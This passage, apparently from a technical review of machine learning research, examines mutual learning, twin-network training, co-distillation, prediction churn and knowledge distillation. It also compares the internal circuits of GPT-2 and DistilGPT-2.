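Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit to the probabilities that networks assign to wrong labels. Both networks soon classify every training image correctly, but for an image of a wolf, one may assign some probability to "dog" and the other to "fox". Mutual learning combines these secondary predictions. Entropy measures how widely a network's predictions spread over the labels. On CIFAR-100, average entropy was 1.71 for a ResNet-32 trained with a peer and 0.26 for one trained alone. Accuracy rose from 69.0 per cent to about 71 per cent. When five networks trained together, using each peer as a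 separate target worked better than using their average, because the average was more sharply peaked on the correct label.

Twin Network Augmentation pulls on the logits instead. Researchers first proposed it for spiking neural networks, whose neurons send discrete pulses. Vandersmissen, Deckers and Oramas (2025), in *Improving Neural Network Accuracy by Concurrently Training with a Twin Network*, applied it to ordinary image classifiers. They train a base network A and a twin B on the joint loss

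L = CE_A + CE_B + α · ‖o_A − o_B‖²

where o_A and o_B are the two lists of logits and α sets the strength of the pull. After training they discard the twin.

The two methods differ because the softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities, discards information. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum, so adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. It also shrinks differences among labels to which both networks give low probability. Suppose there are three labels, and A has the logits (10, 4, 0) while B has (10, 0, 4). Both give the first label a probability of 99.7 per cent, but they rank the other two in opposite orders. The KL divergence is only about 0.01, whereas the squared distance between the logits is 32. With α at 0.005, a value from the experiments, the matching term pushes A's second logit about 16 times as hard as the KL term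 does.

The contrast depends on a setting called the temperature, a number τ that divides the logits before the softmax. Raising τ flattens the probabilities and makes the unlikely labels count for more. For M labels, as τ grows, τ² times the KL divergence approaches

(1 / 2M) · Σ (d_m − d̄)²

where d_m is the difference between the two networks' logits for label m and d̄ is the average of these differences. So KL matching at a high temperature is logit matching that ignores a common shift. Vandersmissen and colleagues base their choice of loss on a related result by Kim and colleagues. The mutual-learning loss they compare against has no temperature, so their experiments can't show whether a high one would work as well.

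Two networks can have matching logits but different features. In a ResNet-18 that sorts images into 200 classes, each logit is a weighted sum of 512 neurons, so at least 312 independent directions in the last hidden layer have no effect on the output. Whether co-trained networks differ along these directions has to be measured.

### How much accuracy improves, and why

Vandersmissen and colleagues trained each combination of network and dataset three times. Some of their results follow. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and ViT-S/16 is a vision transformer.

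| Network | Dataset | Trained alone (%) | Trained with a twin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 95.1 | 95.4 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 77.7 | 79.0 |
| Small convolutional network | TinyImageNet | 37.8 | 38.1 |
| ResNet-18 | TinyImageNet | 59.3 | 64.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | TinyImageNet | 60.1 | 65.1 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.6 | 77.7 |
| ViT-S/16 | ImageNet | 69.8 | 71.8 |

ResNet-18's 5.5-point gain on TinyImageNet is the largest in the study, and most of the feature analysis uses that model and dataset. On full ImageNet the gain was one or two points. Mutual learning came close to the twin method at a learning rate of 0.05, where ResNet-18 reached 63.0 per cent on TinyImageNet with mutual learning, 64.3 with a twin and 57.8 alone. At a rate of 0.1, mutual learning failed to train.

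Adding a second network also adds trainable weights, which could by themselves explain the accuracy gain. To test this, Vandersmissen and colleagues trained single networks with two and four times as many filters per layer. On CIFAR-100 these wider networks reached 79.1 and 79.2 per cent accuracy, about the same as the twin-trained network's 79.0. On TinyImageNet they reached only 60.5 and 60.9 per cent. Extra capacity could therefore account for the gain on CIFAR-100 but not the gain on TinyImageNet.

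Another control replaced the twin with a frozen, fully trained ResNet-18, which turns the method into distillation from a fixed teacher. The base network learned faster at first but ended less accurate than with a twin trained alongside it, and its logits stayed far from the frozen network's. This suggests that the two networks need to adapt to each other. But a frozen twin trained alone is also a weaker model than one that improves along with the base.

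Distillation from a fixed teacher can score lower than training two networks together because the teacher fits its training data too closely. Zhang and colleagues found that a ResNet-32 reached 69.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a fixed, much larger teacher and 70.7 per cent when the two trained together. In *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation*, Anil, Pereyra and colleagues (2018) reproduced the 69.5 per cent with a teacher that was nearly perfect on its training images. Such a teacher adds little to the labels, since its predictions on those images are almost identical to them. With a different saved version of the teacher, ordinary distillation also reached 70.7 per cent.

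Vandersmissen and colleagues had suggested that the twins help each other because they start from different weights and explore different solutions. They tested this by making the twin a copy of the base with one layer re-randomized. The choice of layer made no significant difference to accuracy, and they concluded that the twin's starting weights don't matter. If the twins do need to differ, a small difference at the start must be enough.

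Tiny differences between runs grow during training. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues gave several runs the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, and the runs' weights diverged within 100 steps. The finished networks disagreed on 3.7 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images.

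The size of the twin mattered more than its starting point. ResNet-18 reached 64.8 per cent accuracy on TinyImageNet with a twin of its own size, but 62.2 per cent with a ResNet-50 twin. Larger networks learned more slowly in the early epochs, and Vandersmissen and colleagues suspect that this held the smaller network back. Accuracy rose as α, the strength of the matching, increased to 0.005, then fell slightly at 0.01. At 0.05, ResNet-18 did no better than chance. Starting the matching later in training reduced the gain slightly. Vandersmissen and colleagues did not find a root cause for the improvement.

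### Do twin-trained networks have different features?

Vandersmissen and colleagues compared features by measuring CKA after each of the eight blocks of ResNet-18 and at the logits, using the TinyImageNet validation images.

| Layer | Two networks trained alone | Twin-trained and trained alone | Base and its twin | Mutual-learning pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
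| Block 3 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Block 5 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Block 7 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Block 8 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Logits | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The paper concludes that twin training mainly changes the high-level features and leaves the low-level ones much as they were, but the table gives little support for this. A twin-trained network and an ordinary one differ most at the last block, where their similarity score is 0.64. Two ordinary networks with different seeds score only 0.67 there, so nearly all of the difference would exist without twin training. The first block's scores are too noisy to show whether low-level features changed, because the scores for separately trained networks varied by about 0.3 from run to run.

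The remaining gap of 0.03 at the last block is about ten times the reported spread, so it is probably not noise. But CKA can also fall when two networks express the same features at different strengths.

The study also doesn't compare twin-trained networks from separate runs, a comparison that would show whether co-training makes runs converge. The published numbers are consistent with either answer. If two such networks scored 0.75 at the last block, co-training would be steering runs toward a shared representation slightly different from the ordinary one. If they scored 0.60, twin-trained networks would vary more than ordinary ones, and this alone could explain the 0.64.

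The similarity between a base and its own twin is easier to interpret. They score 0.81, compared with 0.67 for unrelated networks, so training the logits to match also makes the hidden layers more similar. Part of the increase could come from the two networks seeing the same images in the same order, but that part is probably small, since fixing the data order alone hardly changed how often runs disagreed in the experiments by Bhojanapalli and colleagues. The twins score higher at the logits, 0.97, so they produce almost the same outputs from last-block representations that still differ.

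To test whether the features had become more useful, Vandersmissen and colleagues averaged each channel over the image after each block and trained a linear probe to predict the class from these averages. Probes on the twin-trained network were more accurate mainly in the deeper blocks. At the last block, this nearly repeats the accuracy result, because a ResNet's own output layer is also a linear classifier on averaged channels. Probes on the preceding blocks are more informative because they suggest that the improvement builds up over several deep blocks. But probes measure how well a layer separates the classes, and a layer can improve at this by using new features or by giving more weight to old ones.

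### What the pair loses, and what happens under damage

Ensembling, in which several networks make a joint prediction, gives another view of how different two networks are. If they make the same mistakes, averaging their logits gains nothing. Vandersmissen and colleagues compared three kinds of ResNet-18 pair on TinyImageNet:

| Pair | One network (%) | Both averaged (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
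| Trained separately | 59.4 | 63.8 | 4.4 |
| Mutual learning | 63.0 | 65.0 | 2.1 |
| Base and twin | 64.8 | 66.6 | 1.7 |

They emphasize that the base and twin still gain from averaging, so they must have kept some differences. But the gain is well under half of what separately trained networks get, and the shortfall measures how much diversity co-training removed. The pair's higher starting accuracy explains little of the shortfall, since averaging removes only 5 per cent of their errors, compared with 11 per cent for separate networks. The single twin-trained network also beats the average of two ordinary ones, so its improvement can't come only from absorbing the benefit of an ensemble.

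The study tested robustness on TinyImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the test images at five strengths each. Average accuracy was about 29 per cent for the ordinary network and 32.5 per cent for the twin-trained one. (The published average for the ordinary network is 29.9, but the individual results average 29.2.) The twin-trained network did better on every corruption, and Vandersmissen and colleagues take this as proof of stronger representations.

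However, most of the improvement on corrupted images follows from the twin-trained network's higher accuracy on clean images, where it was 5.5 points better. With or without twin training, a network keeps about half of its clean accuracy when the images are corrupted. Twin training raised this share for brightness changes (from 61 to 65 per cent) and snow (from 46 to 50), left it at 35 for Gaussian noise, and lowered it for impulse noise (from 41 to 39).

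Zhang and colleagues tested a different kind of damage by adding random noise to every weight of MobileNets trained to recognize pedestrians across cameras. The training loss rose much less in a mutually trained network than in one trained alone. They infer that mutual learning finds a wider minimum, a region where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. This is more direct evidence of robustness, but noise of a fixed size changes large weights proportionally less, so differences in weight size could contribute to the result. Unlike ablation, adding noise to all the weights also doesn't show whether the network depends less on any particular neuron.

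### When peers become too similar

Zhang and colleagues noted that networks trained by mutual learning become somewhat more similar. Later researchers treated this as a defect and called it *homogenization*. Once the networks give nearly the same predictions, the matching term adds almost nothing new.

Chen, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *Online Knowledge Distillation with Diverse Peers*, tracked the average distance between the predictions of each pair of peers during training. In two earlier methods, CL-ILR and ONE, where every peer learns from the same pooled target, the distance grew quickly at the start, then fell, and began to rise again only after the learning rate dropped at epoch 150.

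Chen and colleagues' remedy, OKDDip, gives each peer its own target, a weighted mix of all the peers' predictions. The network learns the weights, and two peers can give each other different weights. A separate network, the group leader, learns from the average of the peers' predictions and is the only one they keep. Their results for ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100, where the networks are branches that share their early layers, show that homogenization is harmful.

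| Method | Error of one peer (%) | Error of the ensemble (%) | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching between peers | 27.8 | 23.7 | 4.1 |
| CL-ILR | 27.4 | 27.0 | 0.4 |
| ONE | 26.5 | 24.9 | 1.6 |
| OKDDip | 27.8 | 23.5 | 4.3 |

The pooled targets improved individual peers but made the ensemble worse. With OKDDip, a randomly chosen peer was no better than one trained without matching, so keeping the peers different also removed most of what they gained from one another. The benefit appeared in the group leader, whose error was 25.6 per cent. This looks more like ordinary distillation from a diverse ensemble, done in one stage, than mutual improvement.

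*Diversified Mutual Learning for Deep Metric Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2020) found the same trade-off in image retrieval. The networks place similar images close together, and the matching term compares the distances between images, so it directly affects how each network arranges them. The study trained four networks, which started from the same pretrained weights except in the last layer. On a dataset of car models, mutual learning raised the share of searches with a correct first result from about 85 per cent to 86 for single networks, but lowered it from 89.9 to 87.9 for the four combined. Park and colleagues then updated some networks less often and gave each one differently altered images. The combined score rose to 91.5, and the best single network reached 89.1.

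When Vandersmissen and colleagues gave the base and the twin differently altered versions of the same image, the matching loss rose sharply and training suffered. They suspect the logits became too different to match.

*Channel Self-Supervision for Online Knowledge Distillation* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) tried to separate peers by changing the task. It hid a different part of the internal feature maps from each branch and trained the branch to predict both the image's class and which part was hidden. The branches' predictions moved further apart throughout training, and in a two-dimensional plot of the last hidden layer, each class split into three clusters, one per branch. This is evidence that the branches learned different representations, but they had to encode which part was missing, so some of the difference is unrelated to recognizing the image. Ensembles of these branches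 beat those of ONE and OKDDip. ONE also beat OKDDip in these tests, the reverse of what Chen and colleagues had found, so a larger distance between predictions doesn't reliably make a better ensemble.

*Model and Feature Diversity for Bayesian Neural Networks in Mutual Learning* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studies jointly trained networks that learn a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Maximizing the distance between the peers' features did not reliably help, perhaps because the features kept moving apart until the peers could no longer learn from each other. A bounded penalty on a mixture of features from several layers, combined with a similar penalty that separated the weights, worked better. Together, the two penalties raised ResNet-20's average accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 68.4 to 69.4 per cent, compared with 69.0 for the weight penalty alone and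 68.8 for the feature penalty alone. Distant weights don't guarantee different features, though, because reordering a layer's neurons changes the weights a lot without changing what the network computes.

Homogenization is most harmful when the networks have to correct each other. In semi-supervised learning, where most training images have no labels, two networks can check each other's guesses only while they make different mistakes. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019) report in *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?* that under plain co-training the two networks gradually became the same function. To prevent this, they trained each network on the other's adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to fool a particular network. *Deep Co-Training for Semi-Supervised Image Recognition* (2018) had introduced this idea. If each network resists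 the images that fool the other, the two should agree on normal images but have different weaknesses.

### Making separate runs agree

The studies of homogenization compare networks from the same training run. Engineers who maintain a commercial service care more about separate runs, because they retrain their models regularly. A retrained model can match the old one's accuracy and still change many individual predictions, which engineers call *prediction churn*. For classifiers, churn is the same as disagreement, the share of test inputs that two models label differently.

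Anil and colleagues proposed *co-distillation* partly to reduce churn. Several copies of a network train in parallel, at first on the labels alone. Each copy then adds a loss term that pulls its predictions toward the average prediction of the others. They matched predictions because an output such as "dog" means the same thing in every copy, while weights have no fixed meaning across copies. One copy may have the same hidden neurons as another in a different order, or may have rotated the space they span, so averaging weights or gradients makes no sense unless the copies are already very similar. Predictions also change slowly, so each copy could learn from an outdated version of the others, which made the method practical across many machines.

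Anil and colleagues compared co-distillation with two forms of label smoothing on a large collection of web text. Co-distillation did better than both, so softer labels alone would not explain its benefit. It also helped much more when the two copies were trained on different parts of the data than when they were trained on the same part. Each copy's predictions must therefore have carried information about text that the other copy hadn't been trained on.

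To measure churn, they trained a network to predict clicks on advertisements and retrained it from scratch. The predicted click probabilities of two ordinary runs differed by 0.029 on average. The difference was 0.022 for two ensembles of two networks each, and 0.019 for two co-distilled networks, one from each of two separate runs, which is about 35 per cent less than for ordinary runs. This experiment compares separate runs, which the twin study does not, but it compares only their outputs.

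Averaging could produce most of this effect. Suppose each network's prediction is a part common to all runs plus a random deviation. Averaging two networks' predictions shrinks the typical deviation by about 29 per cent (a factor of √2). If each co-distilled network ends up predicting close to its pair's average, separate runs will agree more, even if they reach their predictions through different features.

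Bhojanapalli and colleagues extended the test to image classifiers, with ten runs per method. Their version of co-distillation adds the KL divergences in both directions and gradually strengthens this term. They compared one network from each run.

| Dataset | Churn, ordinary (%) | Churn, co-distilled (%) | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, co-distilled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 94.0 | 94.6 |
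| CIFAR-100 | 26.8 | 17.7 | 73.3 | 76.6 |
| ImageNet | 15.2 | 11.5 | 76.0 | 76.7 |
| iNaturalist | 27.0 | 21.7 | 61.0 | 61.6 |

More accurate models have fewer opportunities to disagree, but higher accuracy explains only a small part of co-distillation's reductions in churn. On ImageNet, co-distillation cut errors by 3 per cent and churn by 25 per cent. On CIFAR-100, weight decay cut errors by 15 per cent and churn by 17 per cent, so agreement improved roughly in step with accuracy. Adding co-distillation then cut errors by a further 12 per cent and churn by a further 34 per cent.

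Most of the additional agreement is on mistakes. When an ordinary CIFAR-100 model misclassified an image, a retrained one gave a different answer 69 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent under co-distillation. On correctly classified images, churn fell only from 11.4 to 9.1 per cent. The shared errors are some evidence that separate co-distilled runs are more alike in what they compute. They are weaker evidence about features, and neither study of co-distillation compared the hidden layers of separate runs.

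Bhojanapalli and colleagues also varied what the runs shared. On CIFAR-10, ordinary runs of a ResNet-32 had a churn of 8.0 per cent. Fixing the starting weights reduced it to 5.7 per cent, while fixing only the data order left it at 7.9. Fixing both removed churn entirely on CPUs but not on GPUs. Making the network more confident, which should prevent small differences from changing its answer, had little effect by itself. On CIFAR-100, the better of two penalties that encouraged confidence reduced churn only from 26.8 to 25.6 per cent.

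The opposite approach can make retrained models agree too. Shamir and Coviello (2020), in *Anti-Distillation*, keep a whole ensemble and push its members apart. For each pair of members i and j, they multiply the two logits for each example and average over a batch to get C_ij. They then add to the loss

λ · ½ · Σ (C_ij)², summed over all i ≠ j

so that the members' outputs become less correlated. The aim is for the members to cover more of the possible solutions, so that their average varies less between runs. In 20 runs on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this reduced the share of digits that two retrained ensembles labelled differently from 0.64 to 0.38 per cent. Accuracy stayed at 99.2 per cent.

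Training peers to be either more or less alike can make separate runs agree more. Similarity within a run is therefore a poor guide to similarity between runs, and the high CKA between a base network and its twin can't replace the missing comparison between twin-trained networks from separate runs.

Greater diversity may not fully explain why anti-distillation works, however. Shamir and Coviello also tested it on a private advertising dataset with hundreds of billions of examples. Predictions of retrained models differed by 11.3 per cent for single networks and 6.5 per cent for ensembles of three. Adding the anti-distillation penalty to the ensembles reduced the difference to 4.2 per cent at λ = 1 and 2.9 per cent at λ = 5. But training can also lower the usual penalty by moving all the logits toward zero, without making the networks more diverse. A version that first subtracts each member's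 average, and so targets only shared variation, reduced the difference only to 6.1 per cent at λ = 1.

The drop in accuracy also suggests that the penalty may have shifted the overall level of the predictions. At λ = 5, the log loss, which depends on the exact probabilities, worsened by 4.7 per cent, while a loss that depends only on how the model ranks the advertisements worsened by 0.3 per cent. On MNIST, the version that subtracts averages worked about as well as the usual one, so this concern applies mainly to the advertising result.

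## Does a distilled student keep its teacher's features and circuits?

Co-trained networks all learn at the same time, but in *distillation*, engineers first train one network, the teacher, and freeze it. They then train a second network, the student, to reproduce the teacher's outputs. The student is usually smaller and takes less compute to run, but distillation can also improve the accuracy of a student as large as its teacher. A student can match its teacher's outputs without working the same way, so an explanation of how the teacher reaches its answers may not apply to the student.

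### What a teacher adds to the labels

The usual loss for a student has two terms:

L = γ · CE + α · τ² · KL( softmax(z_t / τ) ‖ softmax(z_s / τ) )

CE is the cross-entropy on the correct labels, z_t and z_s are the logits of the teacher and the student, γ and α set the weight of each term, and τ is again the temperature that divides the logits. Suppose a teacher gives a photograph of a husky the logits 10 for "dog", 4 for "wolf" and 0 for "truck". At τ = 1, the probabilities are 99.7 per cent, 0.2 per cent and almost zero. At τ = 4, they are 77, 17 and 6 per cent, so the student gets a much stronger signal about the wrong answers. Raising the temperature also shrinks the gradients roughly in proportion to 1/τ², and the factor τ² compensates for this.

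Researchers call these probabilities *soft targets*. The label "dog" is identical for every dog, whereas soft targets differ from one photograph to the next.

*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a linear classifier to explain how much the extra information in a teacher's scores can constrain a student. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant to get a score, and outputs yes if the score is positive. A label gives only the sign of the score, so many sets of weights fit the labels. With the teacher's exact score, each example gives the student an equation to satisfy. If there are m inputs, m + 1 suitably independent examples leave only one solution, the teacher's weights and constant.

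For example, suppose a teacher's score is twice the value of "shape" and ignores "colour", and the label is the sign of the score. Three training examples have (shape, colour) values of (1, 2), (2, 1) and (−1, −1). Shape and colour have the same sign in each example, so a student that uses only colour gets every label right. The teacher's scores are 2, 4 and −2, and no linear function of colour alone can produce all three. A linear student that matches the scores has to use shape.

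This isn't guaranteed in deep networks, because different features can combine into the same logits. But the example shows why a teacher could affect which of several redundant features a student learns, even on data where any of them would predict the labels.

### The multi-view theory

In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) propose that soft targets pass on features the student would otherwise miss. Their theory applies to "multi-view" data, where each class has several features, any one of which is enough to identify it. *Feature Kernel Distillation* gives the example of a car, which is recognizable by its wheels, windows or headlights.

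Suppose a network trains on 100 photographs of cars. Of these, 80 show both wheels and windows, 10 show only wheels, and 10 show only windows. The network's random starting weights make it respond slightly more to wheels than to windows. Training strengthens this response, and soon the network recognizes the 90 cars with visible wheels. Those photographs then contribute almost nothing to the loss. The 10 windows-only photographs are too few to teach the network a general window detector, so it memorizes them individually, according to the summary of the theory in *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022). The network gets every training image right but fails on new photographs that show only windows.

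A network with another seed might learn windows and fail on cars that show only wheels. An average of several networks can recognise both kinds of car photograph. Its outputs also give the student useful soft targets. If a boat has a windscreen like a car's, the networks that learned windows respond to it, and the ensemble might assign the photograph probabilities of 90 per cent boat and 10 per cent car. A student that detects only wheels can't reproduce the 10 per cent, so it has to learn to detect windows too.

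Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for a two-layer convolutional network on data built to have the multi-view structure. Let μ be the share of images that show only one view, which is 20 per cent in the car example. A single network has an error of about 0.5μ, because it misclassifies half of those images. An ensemble of enough networks has an error of at most 0.01μ, and so does a single student distilled from it. *Self-distillation*, where one network teaches another of the same architecture, gives an error of at most 0.26μ. About half the time, the student would have learned the other view on its own, so it learns both. Otherwise it learns only its teacher's view and does no better than its teacher.

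They also trained real image classifiers. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100 for ordinary networks and for students distilled from an ensemble of such networks.

| Network | One ordinary (%) | Ordinary, averaged (%) | Gain | One distilled (%) | Distilled, averaged (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.7 | 76.9 | 5.2 | 73.6 | 75.6 | 2.0 |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.4 | 81.1 | 4.8 | 78.9 | 80.4 | 1.4 |
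| ResNet-28-10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 3.2 | 83.8 | 84.9 | 1.1 |

Averaging several distilled networks raises accuracy less than half as much as averaging ordinary ones. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that each student has learned most of the ensemble's features and that the students vary less. The ensemble's larger size alone doesn't explain its advantage, because the sum of ten ResNet-28-2 networks trained as a single model reached only 73.2 per cent accuracy. Ensembling didn't help on artificial data without multiple views.

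These results fit the theory, but the experiments measured only outputs. Students that imitate similar targets would make similar mistakes even if they used different features, and the same problem arises with co-trained networks. The theory also assumes that networks with different seeds learn different views. Hermann and Lampinen found that networks with different seeds tend to favor the same redundant feature, the one that is easier to learn. If windows were much easier to learn than wheels, every member of the ensemble would learn windows, and the student would learn nothing about wheels. So the multi-view account is most plausible for features that are about equally easy to learn.

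### GPT-2 and its six-layer student

*Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compares GPT-2 small with its student DistilGPT-2, released by Hugging Face, to see whether particular mechanisms survive distillation. GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each contains 12 *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), which processes each token separately. DistilGPT-2 has the same design but with 6 layers, and 82 million parameters instead of 124 million.

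The main task was to continue a sequence of numerals scattered through filler text, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." Haskins and Adams measured performance by the *logit difference*, the logit of the correct next numeral minus the logit of the last numeral in the prompt. A difference of x means that the model assigns the correct numeral eˣ times the probability of the last one. GPT-2 averaged 6.12 and DistilGPT-2 averaged 3.75, so both could do the task.

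To find each model's circuit, they went through its heads and MLPs layer by layer, first backward and then forward. They replaced each component's activations with their average on prompts with scrambled sequences, and kept the component in the circuit if this cut the logit difference by at least 20 per cent. They then tested the connections between the remaining components similarly. The circuits kept about 80 per cent of the logit difference in both models when everything else was disabled. When they disabled only the circuit, both models gave the wrong numeral a slightly higher logit than the correct one.

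Three important heads in GPT-2 had clear counterparts in DistilGPT-2, and a fourth had none. The table gives the effect of ablating each head, first as a percentage and then as an absolute drop in logit difference, calculated from the baselines of 6.12 and 3.75.

| Role of the head | In GPT-2 | In DistilGPT-2 | Drop in GPT-2 | Drop in DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the numerals | Layer 4, head 4 | Layer 2, head 4 | 33% (2.03) | 88% (3.29) |
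| Moves them to the final token | Layer 7, head 11 | Layer 3, head 11 | 42% (2.55) | 73% (2.73) |
| Finds the successor | Layer 9, head 1 | Layer 4, head 1 | 35% (2.14) | 78% (2.91) |
| Detects similar items | Layer 1, head 5 | None found | 28% (1.70) | – |

Haskins and Adams infer that the student relies more heavily on each head than the teacher does and lacks backups. When a head is removed, the student's logit difference falls 1.7 to 2.6 times as much as the teacher's in percentage terms, but only 1.1 to 1.6 times as much in absolute terms. The mover head contributes almost the same amount in both models. Losing a head does bring the student closer to failing, but partly because its logit difference is lower to begin with.

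The same caution applies to the average over all heads and MLPs, where ablating one component lowered performance by 3.1 per cent in GPT-2 and 12.2 per cent in DistilGPT-2. The student's drop is about four times as large in relative terms, but only about two and a half times as large in absolute terms. The student also spreads its computation over half as many components, so any six-layer model might be nearly as fragile, distilled or not.

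The missing head got its name from earlier research, which described it as detecting repeated items. Linear probes suggested that it mainly encodes the previous numeral, but they identified that numeral from the head's output with only 18 per cent accuracy. DistilBERT, a student of BERT, also had no counterpart to BERT's version of this head.

The MLPs changed as well. The MLP in the student's layer 4 resembled those in the teacher's layers 9 and 10, with similarities of 0.63 and 0.69 between their main directions of variation, where 1 is a perfect match. The correct numeral also emerged around these layers in both models. Haskins and Adams conclude that the student merged two MLPs into one, which is plausible, but similar activations don't prove that one MLP does both jobs. The MLP in the teacher's layer 8 pushes the output slightly toward repeating the last numeral, and Haskins and Adams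 found nothing like it in the student.

Even matched heads can differ in what they do. The head that finds the successor ranked the correct numeral among its five most favoured tokens in 87 per cent of examples in GPT-2 and 97 per cent in DistilGPT-2. But GPT-2's head also favoured the last numeral in 59 per cent of examples, against 4 per cent for DistilGPT-2's, so it would be wrong to describe the student's head as partly copying, as one could the teacher's.

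### How much does a high alignment score mean?

Comparing circuits by hand takes a long time, so Haskins and Adams also propose an automatic alignment score. It pairs each component in the teacher with the most similar one of the same type in the student, and then averages

S · (1 − |I_T − I_S|)

over all the pairs. S is the similarity of the two components' activations. I_T and I_S are their influences, meaning the performance lost when one ablates the component, divided by the largest such loss in the same model.

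GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 score 0.95 on numeral sequences, but GPT-2 also scores 0.77 with DistilBERT, which has a different architecture and teacher. The useful range of the score therefore seems to start well above zero. One reason is that most components have little influence on any given task, so their second factor is close to 1 whatever they do. Matching each component with its most similar partner raises the average further.

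The score also stays high when the student can't do the task. On sequences of number words, the logit difference is 3.81 for GPT-2 and −1.64 for DistilGPT-2, yet their alignment is 0.94. It is 0.92 on a name-identification task that the student also fails. The figure of 0.95 came from 384 examples. With 100 examples it was 0.87, and other reasonable ways of normalizing influence and pairing components gave 0.81 to 0.95. The ranking of the three teacher–student pairs stayed the same, so the score may be useful for comparing students, but it doesn't establish that a given student has kept its teacher's mechanism. A second GPT-2 trained from a different seed would be a fairer reference point than DistilBERT.

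### One circuit fails and another survives

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, examined the same two models on two other tasks. In the first, indirect object identification, the model has to name the person who receives something. For example, it should continue "Anna and Paul went to the park. Paul gave a ball to" with "Anna". GPT-2 preferred the right name in 94.8 per cent of cases and DistilGPT-2 in 35.2 per cent, which is worse than guessing between the two names. DistilGPT-2 may favour whichever name appears more often, but Faumi and Sumanathilaka didn't test this.

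Earlier researchers had traced GPT-2's method for this task to 26 heads, 19 of them in layers 6 to 11. The last stage consists of "name movers", which attend to the correct name and copy it. Faumi and Sumanathilaka searched DistilGPT-2 for heads that do the same job. Some had attention patterns that correlated with a name mover's at up to 0.78, but none preferentially attended to the correct name. Haskins and Adams also found loose counterparts to several of GPT-2's heads in the student. Heads in two models can therefore look similar even when only one of the models can do the task.

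The second task uses prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 32. DistilGPT-2 did well, with 87.3 per cent accuracy against GPT-2's 94.0. Head 1 in layer 9 of GPT-2 is important for this comparison, and head 1 in layer 4 of DistilGPT-2 had almost the same attention pattern, with an average correlation of 0.945. Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as actively remapping a late mechanism into a shallower network. They suggest that a circuit survives distillation if its essential steps fit into DistilGPT-2's six layers.

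The match may have a simpler explanation in how DistilGPT-2 was initialized. According to Faumi and Sumanathilaka, its creators started it with every other layer of GPT-2 rather than with random weights. The three heads that Haskins and Adams matched have the same numbers in both models (1, 4 and 11), as they would if their weights had been copied. If heads could end up in any of the 12 positions, all three would keep their numbers by chance only once in 1,728 times. The student's comparison head is also the head that finds successors in the numeral task, so both studies may be describing one inherited component.

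However, inheritance can't be the full explanation. If the student's layer 4 began as a copy of GPT-2's layer 9, it also began with copies of two name movers, but those copies no longer work as name movers. They may depend on earlier parts of the circuit that the student lacks, or further training may have changed them.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka also compared whole layers using CKA. When they paired layers at the same relative depth, similarity was almost 1 in the early layers, 0.97 in the middle and 0.79 in the late ones. The high early values are unsurprising if the student started with the teacher's weights. They applied sparse autoencoders taken from GPT-2 to both models, so this part of their analysis can't detect features that only the student has.

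### Distilled or just smaller?

DistilGPT-2 has half as many layers as GPT-2 and was also trained with a teacher, so either could explain how the two models differ. Separating these effects would require training another six-layer GPT-2 from the same copied layers and on the same text, but without soft targets. If that model also lost the name movers and became more fragile, the cause would be its size. Neither Haskins and Adams nor Faumi and Sumanathilaka include such a model, so their results describe the small student but can't show which of its differences distillation caused.

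The larger pair that Haskins and Adams tested has the same problem. NVIDIA's Minitron-4B began as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with half its layers removed, and then learned from soft targets. Ablating one component lowered performance by an average of 2.2 per cent in the student and 0.8 per cent in the teacher. The student's baseline was slightly higher than the teacher's, so a lower baseline can't explain the student's larger drop, but having half as many layers could still explain much of it.

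Allen-Zhu and Li include a suitable control by comparing distilled networks with networks of the same architecture that learned from labels. Ojha and colleagues also use this control, which they call the independent student.

### Invariances and weaknesses

Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher, a distilled student and an independent student for each comparison, and averaged the results over two runs. Besides matching soft targets, they tried two methods that match the teacher's internal features. One trains the student to copy a middle layer of the teacher. The other, contrastive distillation, pulls the student's last hidden layer toward the teacher's representation of the same image and away from the teacher's representations of other images.

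In one experiment, a ResNet-50 teacher trained on photographs with randomly altered colours, which made its answers less dependent on colour. The ResNet-18 students saw only photographs with normal colours. Each network was then tested on how often it kept its answer when the colours of an image were altered. The teacher kept its answer for 92.5 per cent of images, and the independent student for 71.3 per cent. The student trained to match the teacher's soft targets reached 82.1 per cent, about halfway between them. Students distilled from a teacher without colour training scored considerably lower, so the effect came from this teacher's properties and not from distillation in general.

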